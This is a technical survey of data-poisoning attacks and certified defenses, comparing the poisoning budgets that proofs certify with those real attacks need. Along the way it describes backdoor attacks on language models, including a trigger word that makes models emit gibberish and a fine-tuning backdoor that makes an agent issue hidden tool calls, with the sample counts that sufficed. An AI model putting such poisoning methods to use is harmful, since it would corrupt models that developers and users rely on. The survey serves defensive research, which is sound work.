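# Certified poisoning budgets and the budgets that real attacks need

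## Poisoning budgets and the two ways of measuring them

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, deletes or alters training examples to change how a machine-learning model trained on them behaves. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts these attacks mainly by aim. Availability attacks make a model perform worse overall. Targeted attacks change its output on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor attacks plant a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Large models are vulnerable because developers train them on text and images from the open web, where anyone can publish, and nobody reviews the whole collection first.

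In a well-known image example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a sign detector on 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, plus altered copies of the stop-sign photographs. They pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop sign in each copy and labeled it as a speed-limit sign. On ordinary photographs the detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack. When the yellow square was present, the detector classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

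In text, the trigger can be a string of characters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, wrote documents that open with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by the trigger, which is the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Language models trained on enough of these documents produced normal text until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and gibberish after it.

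Some poisoning attacks need no trigger. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who corrupts a lender's training data so that the model approves that applicant's loan.

A certified defense against such attacks is a way of training a model that lets one prove its prediction on a given input will stay the same, whatever an attacker does to at most some number of training samples. That number is the certified radius of the prediction, and it usually lies between a handful and a few hundred. Attack experiments measure how many poisoned samples were enough for an attack to succeed. The two numbers often count different things and often apply to different models, so comparing them directly may not show whether attacks or defenses are ahead.

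### What counts as one change

A poisoning budget is the number of training samples an attacker may change. This number can differ by a factor of two, depending on whether replacing a sample counts as one change or as two (a deletion and an insertion).

The broadest convention allows both insertions and deletions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) measures an attack by the symmetric difference between the clean and poisoned training sets, which is the number of insertions plus deletions that turn one into the other. Replacing a sample counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version and inserts a new one. A certified radius of 9 therefore covers nine inserted images but only four replaced ones. By the same count, an attacker who adds 250 stickered stop signs to a dataset needs a budget of 250, and one who overwrites 250 existing photographs needs 500.

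A more limited attacker can only flip labels. This is realistic when the samples come from a trusted source and the labels come from cheap outside labor. Papers on label flips usually count each flip as one change, but it counts as two in symmetric difference because it is a deletion plus an insertion. Because the attacker has fewer options, a larger budget can often be certified, but that guarantee doesn't cover inserted samples. A guarantee in symmetric difference does cover label flips.

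Other work limits how much each sample may change. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) let an attacker shift every pixel of a poisoned image by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, so that the image still looks natural to a human inspector. Every attack they tested became less effective under that limit. The budget here has two parts, the number of images and the size of the change to each. Some proofs instead bound the total change across the entire training set. That bound cannot be converted into a number of samples, because a single wholly new image may exceed a total that thousands of faint edits would stay within.

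### Count or fraction

Researchers also disagree about whether to report the budget as a count or as a share of the data, and the choice changes how alarming the same attack looks. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs, 250 poisoned samples make up 0.5% of the data. The 250 documents that sufficed in experiments by Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of their largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.5% of that model's 260 billion training tokens would take 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 770,000 documents of the same length. An attacker could produce 250 documents in an afternoon but would need a major publishing operation to produce 770,000.

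For a long time, the standard measure was the fraction of the training set that was poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this measure by holding the fraction at 1% and varying the size of the training set. They found that success rates changed considerably, with no consistent trend across attacks, and concluded that using the same fraction does not make attacks on datasets of different sizes comparable.

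For backdoors, the number of poisoned samples predicts success better than their share of the training data. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), a study of models that learn from images paired with text, reports that the attack success rate stayed almost constant as the training set shrank around a fixed number of poisoned samples. The one clear exception was 75 poisoned samples in a set of more than a million, which suggests a minimum number below which the attack fails. *SilentCall* (2026) looked for such a threshold in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. Its backdoor made a software agent issue hidden tool calls. Across 161 runs on one small language model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when poison made up close to half of the data. The backdoor became common from about 1,000 examples.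 The same runs showed no steady trend with the poisoned fraction.

The number of poisoned samples is mostly the right unit for backdoors, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that neither the number nor the share explains. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the first model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user, the second model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The attack had become strong even though the poisoned share had fallen from 100% to under 5%. The number of poisoned lists doesn't explain the result either, because twenty times as many with no clean ones produced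 at most 4% German answers. The researchers suggest that a model needs contrasting examples before it can tie the behavior to the name. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned samples, however much clean data was added.

Adding more poison can make an attack less successful. With the training set fixed at 30,000 lists, the success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. A budget therefore has to be the maximum number of examples an attacker may poison, since a sensible attacker will poison fewer when that works better.

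The best way to measure a poisoning budget also depends on the attacker's goal. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage without a trigger. They trained pairs of language models, one poisoned and one clean, and measured the relative rise in perplexity (how badly a model predicts the next token) on clean text. The rise roughly follows a power law, $C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction and $C$ and $a$ change with model size and training time. The fraction is therefore the natural variable for this goal. A plausible reason is that clean data counteracts general damage on all inputs, whereas a backdoor only has to work on inputs that contain a rare pattern, where clean data doesn't counteract it.

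A count of poisoned documents is hard to interpret without their size, since one document may hold a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the 250-document experiments, points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page bigger. Certified radii are counts of samples, so a comparison with attacks has to use counts too, and it has to account for the size of the dataset and of each sample.

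### One minimum, two bounds

Fix a training procedure $A$ (including its random seed), a clean training set $D$ and one input $x$. For a backdoor, $x$ is the input with the trigger already in it, such as the stop sign with its sticker. Some smallest number of changes to $D$ would alter the prediction on $x$. In symmetric difference it is

$$r^{*}(x) = \min\{\,|D \ominus D'| : A(D')(x) \neq A(D)(x)\,\},$$

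where $D'$ ranges over all possible poisoned versions of the training set. (If no change whatever could alter the prediction, the minimum is infinite.)

Finding $r^{*}$ by brute force is hopeless. There are more than $10^{40}$ ways to delete just ten samples out of 50,000, each would need its own training run, and insertions add endless further options. What researchers can do is trap the number between two others. A proof that no set of $r$ or fewer changes alters the prediction puts $r^{*}$ at $r+1$ or higher. An attack that alters it with $b$ changes puts $r^{*}$ at $b$ or lower:

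$$r + 1 \;\le\; r^{*}(x) \;\le\; b.$$

A failed attack gives neither bound. Souly and colleagues could not backdoor any of their models with 100 documents, but 100 better-chosen documents might have worked.

The inequality holds only when the proof and the attack concern the same procedure $A$, a condition that casual comparisons often overlook. Certified defenses usually do not train an ordinary model. The defense of Levine and Feizi, for example, splits the training set into many partitions, trains a separate base model on each and lets them vote, so that inserting or deleting one sample can change at most one vote. Suppose that 250 poisoned images are enough to backdoor an ordinary network. Then $r^{*}$ for that network is at most 250, but this bound does not apply to the voting ensemble. The ensemble's minimum could be well above 250, because the images would scatter over the partitions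 and each base model would see only a few of them. It could also be well below 250, because each base model learns from very little data and may be easy to sway, so a few well-placed samples could flip a close vote.

Gupta and colleagues computed both a lower and an upper bound on the minimum number of label flips needed to change the prediction for a single target by a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. They proved that deciding whether this minimum lies below a given threshold is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, found the exact minimum for each part and added up the results. The sum is a valid lower bound because any boundary that gives the attacker the desired prediction must disagree with at least the minimum number of labels in each part. For the upper bound,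 they added many copies of the target input with the attacker's label, trained a classifier, and counted the original samples it misclassified. Flipping those samples' labels makes the data agree with the attacker's classifier, so the minimum cannot be higher than this count.

On Census Income, a dataset with 80,136 training samples, the lower bound averaged 87 flips and the upper bound 2,542, so the true minimum could lie anywhere in a 29-fold range. Whether the flips work also depends on the training procedure. The minimum is defined by whether some linear classifier fits the flipped labels and gives the attacker's answer, but a particular training run may not produce that classifier. Training on the flipped labels produced the desired prediction only about a third of the time on this dataset.

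Sometimes the bounds meet. *FCert* (2024) covers few-shot classification, where a model sorts inputs using only a handful of labeled examples per class. Its proof comes with a matching construction: one poisoned sample beyond the certified radius is enough to change the prediction or at least to force a tie. Earlier, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had paired an approximate ceiling on a defended model's overall loss with an attack on the same model that often came close to it. (Loss is a damage score, so there the proof gives the upper bound and the attack the lower one.)

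*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit that applies to every training procedure. It starts from the number $n$ of clean samples that the most data-efficient learner needs to get a given input right. It conjectures that, with $N$ training samples, no defense can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisoned ones and still be accurate. If $N$ is 50,000 and $n$ is 500, the limit is on the order of 100 poisoned samples. Doubling the data would double the limit, so the best possible defense would tolerate more poisoned samples but the same fraction of them. In ordinary language models, by contrast, a near-constant number of poisoned samples seems to be enough for an attack even as the data grows. This is compatible with the conjecture, which is about the best possible defense, because these models are trained without one. Together, the two results suggest that more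 data helps against backdoors only if the training procedure uses it to defend against them.

### Looseness and shortfall

"The gap" between certified and real budgets can mean either of two distances. Looseness is the distance from the certified radius up to $r^{*}$ for the same defended model, and it measures how far the proof understates the defense. Because samples come in whole numbers, looseness is at least one, and *FCert* reaches that minimum. Shortfall is the distance from the certified radius up to the number of poisoned samples an attacker could place. It depends on who can write to the training data, and it can be very large for web-scale corpora. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that planted comments could reach 0.13% of the documents in a web crawl, about twice Wikipedia's share of one large open corpus.

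To illustrate the difference between the two measures, suppose a company trains a voting ensemble on 50,000 photographs that users upload. For one test photograph, the proof gives a certified radius of 12 insertions, while the best attack anyone has tried needs 65. The true minimum, which nobody at the company can compute, is 40. One determined user with several accounts could get 300 photographs into the training set.

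The looseness is 40 − 12 = 28, but the company can tell only that it lies between 1 and 53, because it knows only that the true minimum is at least 13 and at most 65. The shortfall is 300 − 12 = 288. Removing the looseness would barely reduce the shortfall. Even a perfect proof could raise the radius only to 39, because the ensemble fails at 40, and that would leave a shortfall of 261. To reduce it further, the company would need a different training procedure or stricter control over uploads.

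Now suppose the company caps uploads so that the attacker can place only 30 photographs. The shortfall drops to 18, all of it now from looseness. The ensemble would withstand any 30 insertions on this photograph, but the company has no way of knowing this because the proof covers only 12.

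## Proofs by splitting the training set and voting

Most certified defenses against inserted samples limit each training sample's influence to a small part of the model. Levine and Feizi turned this idea into a proof for neural networks with Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting ensemble introduced above. Later work has improved the voting and the models in the ensemble, but the structure of the proof has hardly changed.

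### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

The method assigns every training sample to one of $k$ partitions with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into a whole number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixels sum to 312,407 goes to partition 7. The rule must depend only on the sample itself. If it used the sample's position in the list, inserting one image at the front could move every later image to a different partition and disturb the whole ensemble.

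A separate base model then trains on each partition. Training must be deterministic, so that the same samples always produce the same model. Neural networks normally depend on random starting weights and the order of the data, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples within each partition and fix the random seed. Otherwise, retraining could change votes even if nobody had touched the data.

At test time, every base model classifies the input and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class with the lower index (its position in the dataset's list of classes). Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of votes for class $c$ on input $x$, and let $c$ be the winner. The theorem says that the prediction on $x$ stays the same for every poisoned training set $D'$ with $|D \ominus D'| \le r(x)$, where

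$$r(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c(x) - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'}(x) + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower index, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise.

Inserting or deleting one sample changes only one partition. Because training is deterministic, the base models for the other partitions stay the same, so $r$ insertions or deletions change at most $r$ votes. A changed vote narrows the winner's lead over a rival by at most two, when it moves from the winner to that rival, so the lead shrinks by at most $2r$. The formula gives the largest $r$ for which, after that loss, the winner is still ahead of every rival or tied with one that would lose the tie-break.

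Suppose 50 base models classify a photograph, and 30 vote for "cat", 11 for "dog" and the other 9 for various classes. "Cat" leads by 19 votes, and half of that, rounded down, gives a radius of 9. After nine changes, "cat" still wins by at least 21 to 20, but a tenth could make "dog" win 21 to 20. The tie rule makes no difference here, but if "dog" had 12 votes, nine changes could produce a tie, and the radius would be 9 if "cat" won ties and 8 if "dog" did.

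Replacing an image can change two votes, because the old and new versions may lie in different partitions. In practice, flipping a label can change only one vote, because the pixel sum stays the same and the image therefore remains in its partition.

The theorem holds whatever the poisoned samples look like, so it covers both crude mislabeled images and carefully disguised ones. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided the trigger doesn't fool the model without poisoning. If a sticker on a stop sign confuses some of the clean base models and changes the vote from 30–11 to 24–17, the radius for that sign falls from 9 to 3. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot count those votes in advance.

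### What the certificates amount to

Each test input has its own radius, so researchers summarize the results with a curve that plots certified accuracy against the poisoning budget. The curve starts at the ensemble's ordinary accuracy when the budget is zero, and it can only fall as the budget exceeds the radius of more inputs. An input that the ensemble misclassifies counts as a failure at every budget, however lopsided the vote. The curve also assumes that the attacker can spend the full budget on each test input separately, so it doesn't describe what a single poisoned training set could do to all the inputs at once.

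*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that, for CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, certified accuracy falls from 70.15% at a budget of 0 to 58.07% at 5, 46.44% at 10 and 19.36% at 20. The median certified radius is the budget at which certified accuracy reaches 50%, so an ensemble whose ordinary accuracy is below 50% has no median radius.

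Levine and Feizi tested their method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column below gives their median radius as a share of the training set.

| Dataset and training samples | Partitions | Samples per partition | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median certified radius | Share of training set |
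|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 0.010% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | none |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 0.051% |
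| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 0.010% |

The MNIST ensemble with 3,000 partitions classifies 93% of test images correctly, even though each base model trains on only about 20 images and is wrong half the time. The ensemble is more accurate than its base models because their wrong votes are split among nine digits, so the correct digit usually still gets the most votes.

CIFAR-10's training set is nearly as large as MNIST's, but its median certified radius is about one fiftieth as big, and achieving even that means accepting an ensemble with 70% accuracy.

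### Why the budget stays small

No certificate of this kind can exceed $k/2$, because even if all $k$ base models agree, the attacker needs to flip only half of their votes. With 50 partitions, the limit is 25 changes, regardless of the dataset or the quality of the base models.

The ceiling of half the number of partitions can make a defense look weaker than it is. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports that a refined version of the method with 1,200 partitions certifies 0% of MNIST test images at 600 poisoned samples. With three times as many poisoned samples, the strongest available attack on overall accuracy lowered an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%. The certified 0% results from the ceiling and isn't evidence that 600 poisoned samples would severely reduce the ensemble's accuracy.

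Using more partitions raises the ceiling but leaves each base model less data to learn from. On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions raised the ceiling from 600 to 1,500, but the median radius rose only from 448 to 509. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions raised the ceiling from 25 to 125, but the median radius fell from 9 to 5.

The median hides part of this trade-off because it is only one point on each curve. In the measurements by Wang and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 ensemble with 50 partitions is slightly ahead at a budget of 10, with 46.44% certified accuracy against 44.31% for 250 partitions. At a budget of 20, the larger ensemble leads with 34.01% against 19.36%. At a budget of 50, it still certifies 13.55% of test images, while the smaller one can certify none. A defender who expects many poisoned samples and can accept low accuracy should therefore choose more partitions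 than they would based on the median alone.

A little algebra shows what sets the limit. Let $N$ be the size of the training set, $s = N/k$ the number of samples per partition, and $m$ the winner's lead as a share of all votes. Ignoring ties and rounding, the radius is $km/2$, and as a share of the training set it is

$$\frac{r}{N} \approx \frac{m}{2s} .$$

Since $m$ is at most 1, base models that need 1,000 samples each cannot support a certificate above 0.05% of the data. If 20 samples are enough, the limit is 2.5%. MNIST has larger certificates than CIFAR-10 because a model can learn something useful about digits from 20 examples but needs far more for photographs of cats and trucks.

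This scales like the $N/n$ limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, with $s$ in place of $n$. Deep Partition Aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit if its base models are as data-efficient as possible. If the conjecture is right, a better scheme than splitting and voting could improve the budget only by a constant factor, and most of the room for improvement is in the base models.

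Certifying against many insertions therefore also lowers accuracy. To certify 250 insertions, an ensemble needs at least 500 partitions, which on CIFAR-10 leaves 100 photographs per base model, or ten per class. Base models trained on twice that much data were right only 35% of the time.

### Why label-flip certificates are larger

If the attacker can change labels but not images, every base model can safely learn from all the images. Levine and Feizi use this in a variant that trains one feature extractor on the full set, without labels. Each base model is a small classifier that takes those features as input and is fitted to the labels in its own partition. To assign partitions, they sort the images by pixel values and deal them out in order, so the partitions are equal in size and flipping labels can't change them.

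On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, each base model has only 50 labels, as in the general defense. Its accuracy is 75.83%, compared with 23.20% for a base model trained only on its own 50 images. The ensemble reaches 89.02% accuracy and a median radius of 392 label flips, or 0.78% of the training set. The corresponding best medians are 645 flips on MNIST and 176 on the traffic signs.

With 50 partitions, the median certificate against label flips on CIFAR-10 was 25, the maximum possible with that many partitions. The base models agreed so consistently that only the number of partitions limited the certificate, which explains why the label-flip variant can benefit from many more partitions than the general defense can.

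An extreme case uses only the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, 13,007 images, with one label per partition. Levine and Feizi sort the images into two clusters without using labels. Each base model then assigns its one label to its image's cluster and the opposite label to the other cluster, so the vote amounts to counting labels. Accuracy is 95.5%, and every correct prediction is certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the data. The labels are needed only to determine which cluster is which digit, so an attacker has to corrupt nearly half of them to change the predictions.

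These guarantees hold only if the images are clean, so a certificate for 392 label flips does not cover even one inserted image. A single altered or inserted image could affect the shared feature extractor and, through it, every base model. An inserted image would also shift the sorted order and so move other images to new partitions.

### Better votes and better base models

Researchers have since raised the general certificates by calculating more precisely how much damage one sample can do, using votes that a plurality count discards, and training better base models.

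Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation takes the first approach. It splits the training set into $kd$ small buckets and copies each bucket into $d$ of $kd$ overlapping training subsets. Each subset holds about $1/k$ of the data, so the base models are about as accurate as before, but there are $d$ times as many of them. A poisoned sample reaches $d$ of the $kd$ base models, the same $1/k$ share as in the original scheme.

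The gain comes from the proof. In Deep Partition Aggregation, the attacker can aim each poisoned sample at a partition whose model votes for the winner, which reduces the winner's lead by two votes. With overlapping subsets, a sample reaches a fixed group of $d$ models, and they rarely all vote the same way. Poisoning a model that already votes for the rival doesn't reduce the lead, and poisoning one that votes for a third class reduces it by only one vote. If a bucket feeds ten models, of which six vote for the winner, two for the rival and two for other classes, poisoning it can reduce the lead by an average of 1.4 votes per model, while the original proof always deducts 2. To get the radius, Wang and colleagues add up these reductions, starting with the most harmful buckets, until the lead is gone.

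Certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. All three gains required 32 times as many base models. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the radius grew for 38% of test images, by an average of 1.18 samples.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changed the voting rule instead. When a base model prefers a third class, a plurality count leaves out the scores it gives the two leading classes. Run-Off Election uses two rounds. The first picks the two classes with the most votes, and in the second, every base model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

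Suppose 50 base models give "cat" 20 votes, "dog" 14 and other classes 16, and "cat" wins ties. Under a plurality vote, four changes can make "dog" win. If 11 of the remaining 16 models prefer "cat" to "dog", "cat" leads the runoff 31 to 19, and "dog" needs seven changes to win it. An attacker could also eliminate "cat" in the first round by lifting two rivals above it, or replace "dog" in the runoff with a class that beats "cat" more easily. The certificate has to use whichever route needs the fewest changes, which makes it harder to compute than a vote margin.

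The runoff needs no extra training. It raised the certified accuracy of plain Deep Partition Aggregation on MNIST from 32.42% to 37.15% at a budget of 500, and on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions from 18.99% to 23.16% at a budget of 40. It helps most at large budgets, where the gains from Finite Aggregation fade. At very small budgets it sometimes lowers accuracy a little, because it also uses predictions from models that are poor at classifying the input.

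Rezaei and colleagues also tried to strengthen the base models by brute force, training several networks on each partition with different random seeds and averaging their scores before the vote. The proof is unchanged because the networks for each partition together cast one vote. For CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the certified accuracies compare as follows.

| Method | Networks trained | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 |
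|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| The same with a runoff | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with a runoff | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| 16 averaged networks per partition, with a runoff | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
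| 32 averaged networks per partition, with a runoff | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

The last row is somewhat suspect. Going from 16 to 32 networks per partition added 20 points at a budget of 20, but the same doubling added less than half a point on the traffic signs, and going from 8 to 16 networks on CIFAR-10 with 250 partitions added almost nothing. The runoff didn't cause the jump, since the 32-network ensemble reaches 46.95% without it. Rezaei and colleagues do not explain the jump, and something besides the number of networks may have differed between the two runs.

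Making the base models learn more from each sample works better than refining the vote, as the formula above would predict. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tested this with data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its training images, such as cropped or recolored ones. With a standard set of augmentation rules and a longer training schedule, base models needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on the traffic signs. When the researchers raised the number of partitions to match, the tolerated budget roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs, at similar certified accuracy. Augmentation rules designed for ImageNet, a different image collection, gave about the same gain on CIFAR-10 as rules designed for CIFAR-10 itself.

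Even simple preprocessing helps. Traffic signs appear in varied light, and a small partition may not contain every sign in every light. When Levine and Feizi first evened out the contrast of the images, the median radius with 50 partitions rose from 20 to 23.

Nearest-neighbor classifiers, a rival family of defenses, show the same effect. They label an image by looking at the most similar training images, and they had tolerated much larger budgets than Deep Partition Aggregation when low accuracy was acceptable. They measure similarity with hand-designed edge features, which no poisoned sample can alter. When the lethal dose paper put a nearest-neighbor rule with those features into the base models, the voting ensemble became about as robust as the rivals, so their advantage had come from the features and not from a better way of resisting poison. Like the clean images in the label-flip variant,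 trusted features give a base model information that the attacker cannot reach and that the model doesn't have to learn from its partition.

### The best certified figures in 2026

For insertions and deletions, the records on these three datasets are several years old. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still describes partition voting as the state of the art against general poisoning, and the defenses it cites for this are the ones described above. Newer certificates, such as those in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), combine random subsets with added noise, and most cover only limited changes to the poisoned images.

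On CIFAR-10, the best tabulated result is the 32-network ensemble, which certifies 51.83% of test images at a budget of 18 and 47.61% at 20. Its median radius is therefore about 19, or 0.04% of the training set. Without that result, which is unexplained, the best median is about 11. At best, six years of work have roughly doubled the CIFAR-10 median. On the traffic signs, the same method certifies 49.61% at a budget of 22, or 0.06% of the data. The augmented ensembles in the lethal dose paper may do better there, but the paper gives curves and not exact values. On MNIST, the original ensemble with 3,000 partitions still has the highest median, at 509, or 0.85%.

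For label flips, 392 on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST are still the largest medians. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report 219 and 356, even though they use a more lenient median that counts only test images the model classifies correctly. However, one of their models still certifies some CIFAR-10 images at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas Levine and Feizi could certify none beyond 500.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) also apply the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tune base models on separate partitions and have them vote on each token of the answer. A proof for text has to account for how changing one token changes the context for all later ones. Ghitu and Wicker certify that the output will not change, and also that a particular harmful output will not appear. The second guarantee is weaker but often more useful,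 because many changes to a text are harmless.

The weaker guarantee, that an attacker cannot force a chosen token, allows a larger budget than the guarantee that the output will not change. With 50 votes again, if 30 are for one token, 11 for another and 9 scattered among others, ten changed votes can be enough to alter the output. Making the attacker's token win takes 16 if it starts with no votes. For models that call software tools, Ghitu and Wicker certify against harmful calls when an attacker modifies up to 0.5% of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, they certify that stretches of eight tokens will not change. Their guarantees cover fine-tuning data but not pretraining data, where poison would reach every model in the ensemble that starts from the same pretrained network. Running the whole ensemble for every answer is also slow, which they list as an open problem.

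### One poisoned sample, one lost vote

All the general certificates in this section make the pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned sample in a partition gives the attacker full control of the base model trained on that partition. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, each partition holds a thousand images, and the proofs assume that poisoning one of them lets the attacker choose the model's vote on any test image.

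The worst case is partly realistic, because an attacker who knows the hash function can spread the poison evenly across the partitions. The attacker chooses where each poisoned image lands by adjusting a few pixels until the sum has the right remainder. It is much less plausible that a single poisoned image would give the attacker complete control of a base model. In the first example, where the vote was 30 to 11, suppose each base model needed five poisoned images before it changed its vote. The attacker would then need 50 images to overturn the prediction, but the certificate would still be 9.

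For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how much poisoning each base model can withstand instead of assuming it. They used base models equivalent to extremely wide neural networks, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. If the weights don't depend on the labels, flipping the labels with the largest weights does the most damage, and one can work out how many flips it takes to make a base model vote for a given class. A second calculation then finds the fewest flips that would change enough votes to change the ensemble's prediction.

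With ten partitions on CIFAR-10, the standard proof cannot certify more than five flips. The new calculation certifies a median of 219 for the same kind of ensemble, so the standard proof accounts for only a small fraction of its robustness. With 1,000 partitions, the new calculation's median was 173. The standard proof assumes that one flip can change a base model's vote. This is nearly true when each model trains on very few labels, so the two kinds of certificate converge as partitions shrink, but it is far too pessimistic for an ensemble of a few models that each train on many labels.

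In several of their experiments, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. Splitting the data makes the standard proof possible, but it can also weaken the defended model.

It is unclear how far this carries over to inserted images. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the 219 figure comes from strongly regularized models, which by design give little weight to any one label. An attacker who inserts an image can make it a near copy of the test input with the wrong label. One such image may affect a base model far more than one flipped label, so the CIFAR-10 radius of 9 could be much tighter than the label-flip results suggest.

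## Proofs by random noise and by bounding the training run

Deep Partition Aggregation removes all randomness from training, so that one sample can change only one vote. Other certified defenses train models on random subsets of the data, or on randomly altered copies of it, and come with a proof that a limited attacker cannot shift the average result by much. Other work leaves the training procedure unchanged and calculates the range of models that an attacker could make it produce.

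### Voting over random subsets

In bagging, an old ensemble method, the defender trains many base models, each on $k$ training samples drawn at random with replacement, and takes a majority vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging is already a certified defense, whatever kind of base model the defender uses.

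Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ of the $n$ training samples. A random subset misses all of them with probability $(1 - r/n)^k$, and a model trained on such a subset votes exactly as it would have without the attack. The attacker therefore controls at most the remaining share of the vote. In the worst case, all of that share moves from the winner to the runner-up, so the prediction cannot change as long as

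$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^{k}\right],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the vote shares of the two leading classes on clean data. On MNIST with subsets of 100 images, replacing 100 of the 60,000 training images contaminates about 15% of the subsets, so a lead of 31 percentage points is enough. With 1,000 base models, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of MNIST test images at this budget. Earlier defenses based on noise or privacy certified none, even on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s.

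Jia and colleagues count a replacement as one change, whereas the symmetric difference counts it as two. Their formulas also give different limits for replacements, insertions and deletions. With a lead of 50 points and the same settings, the prediction tolerates 172 replacements, 243 insertions or 414 deletions.

With a unanimous vote, bagging would tolerate 417 insertions. Deep Partition Aggregation with 100 images per partition has 600 partitions on MNIST, so it can never certify more than 300. Bagging has a higher ceiling because some random subsets contain several poisoned samples while others contain none. With fixed partitions, an attacker can place each poisoned sample so that it corrupts a different vote. But bagging's ceiling still shrinks in proportion as $k$ grows, so it has the same tradeoff between well-trained base models and large certificates.

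The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can train a model on each of the $60{,}000^{100}$ possible draws. The defender instead trains a sample of models and uses their votes to estimate $p_1$ and $p_2$, with a margin for error. If 1,000 models agree unanimously, and the defender accepts a 0.1% chance of any error across 10,000 test images and ten classes, the winner is credited with about 98% of the vote, so the margin weakens the certificate only slightly. The theorem also applies only to the ideal vote over all possible subsets. The defender's actual ensemble approximates that vote and could differ from it when the result is close.

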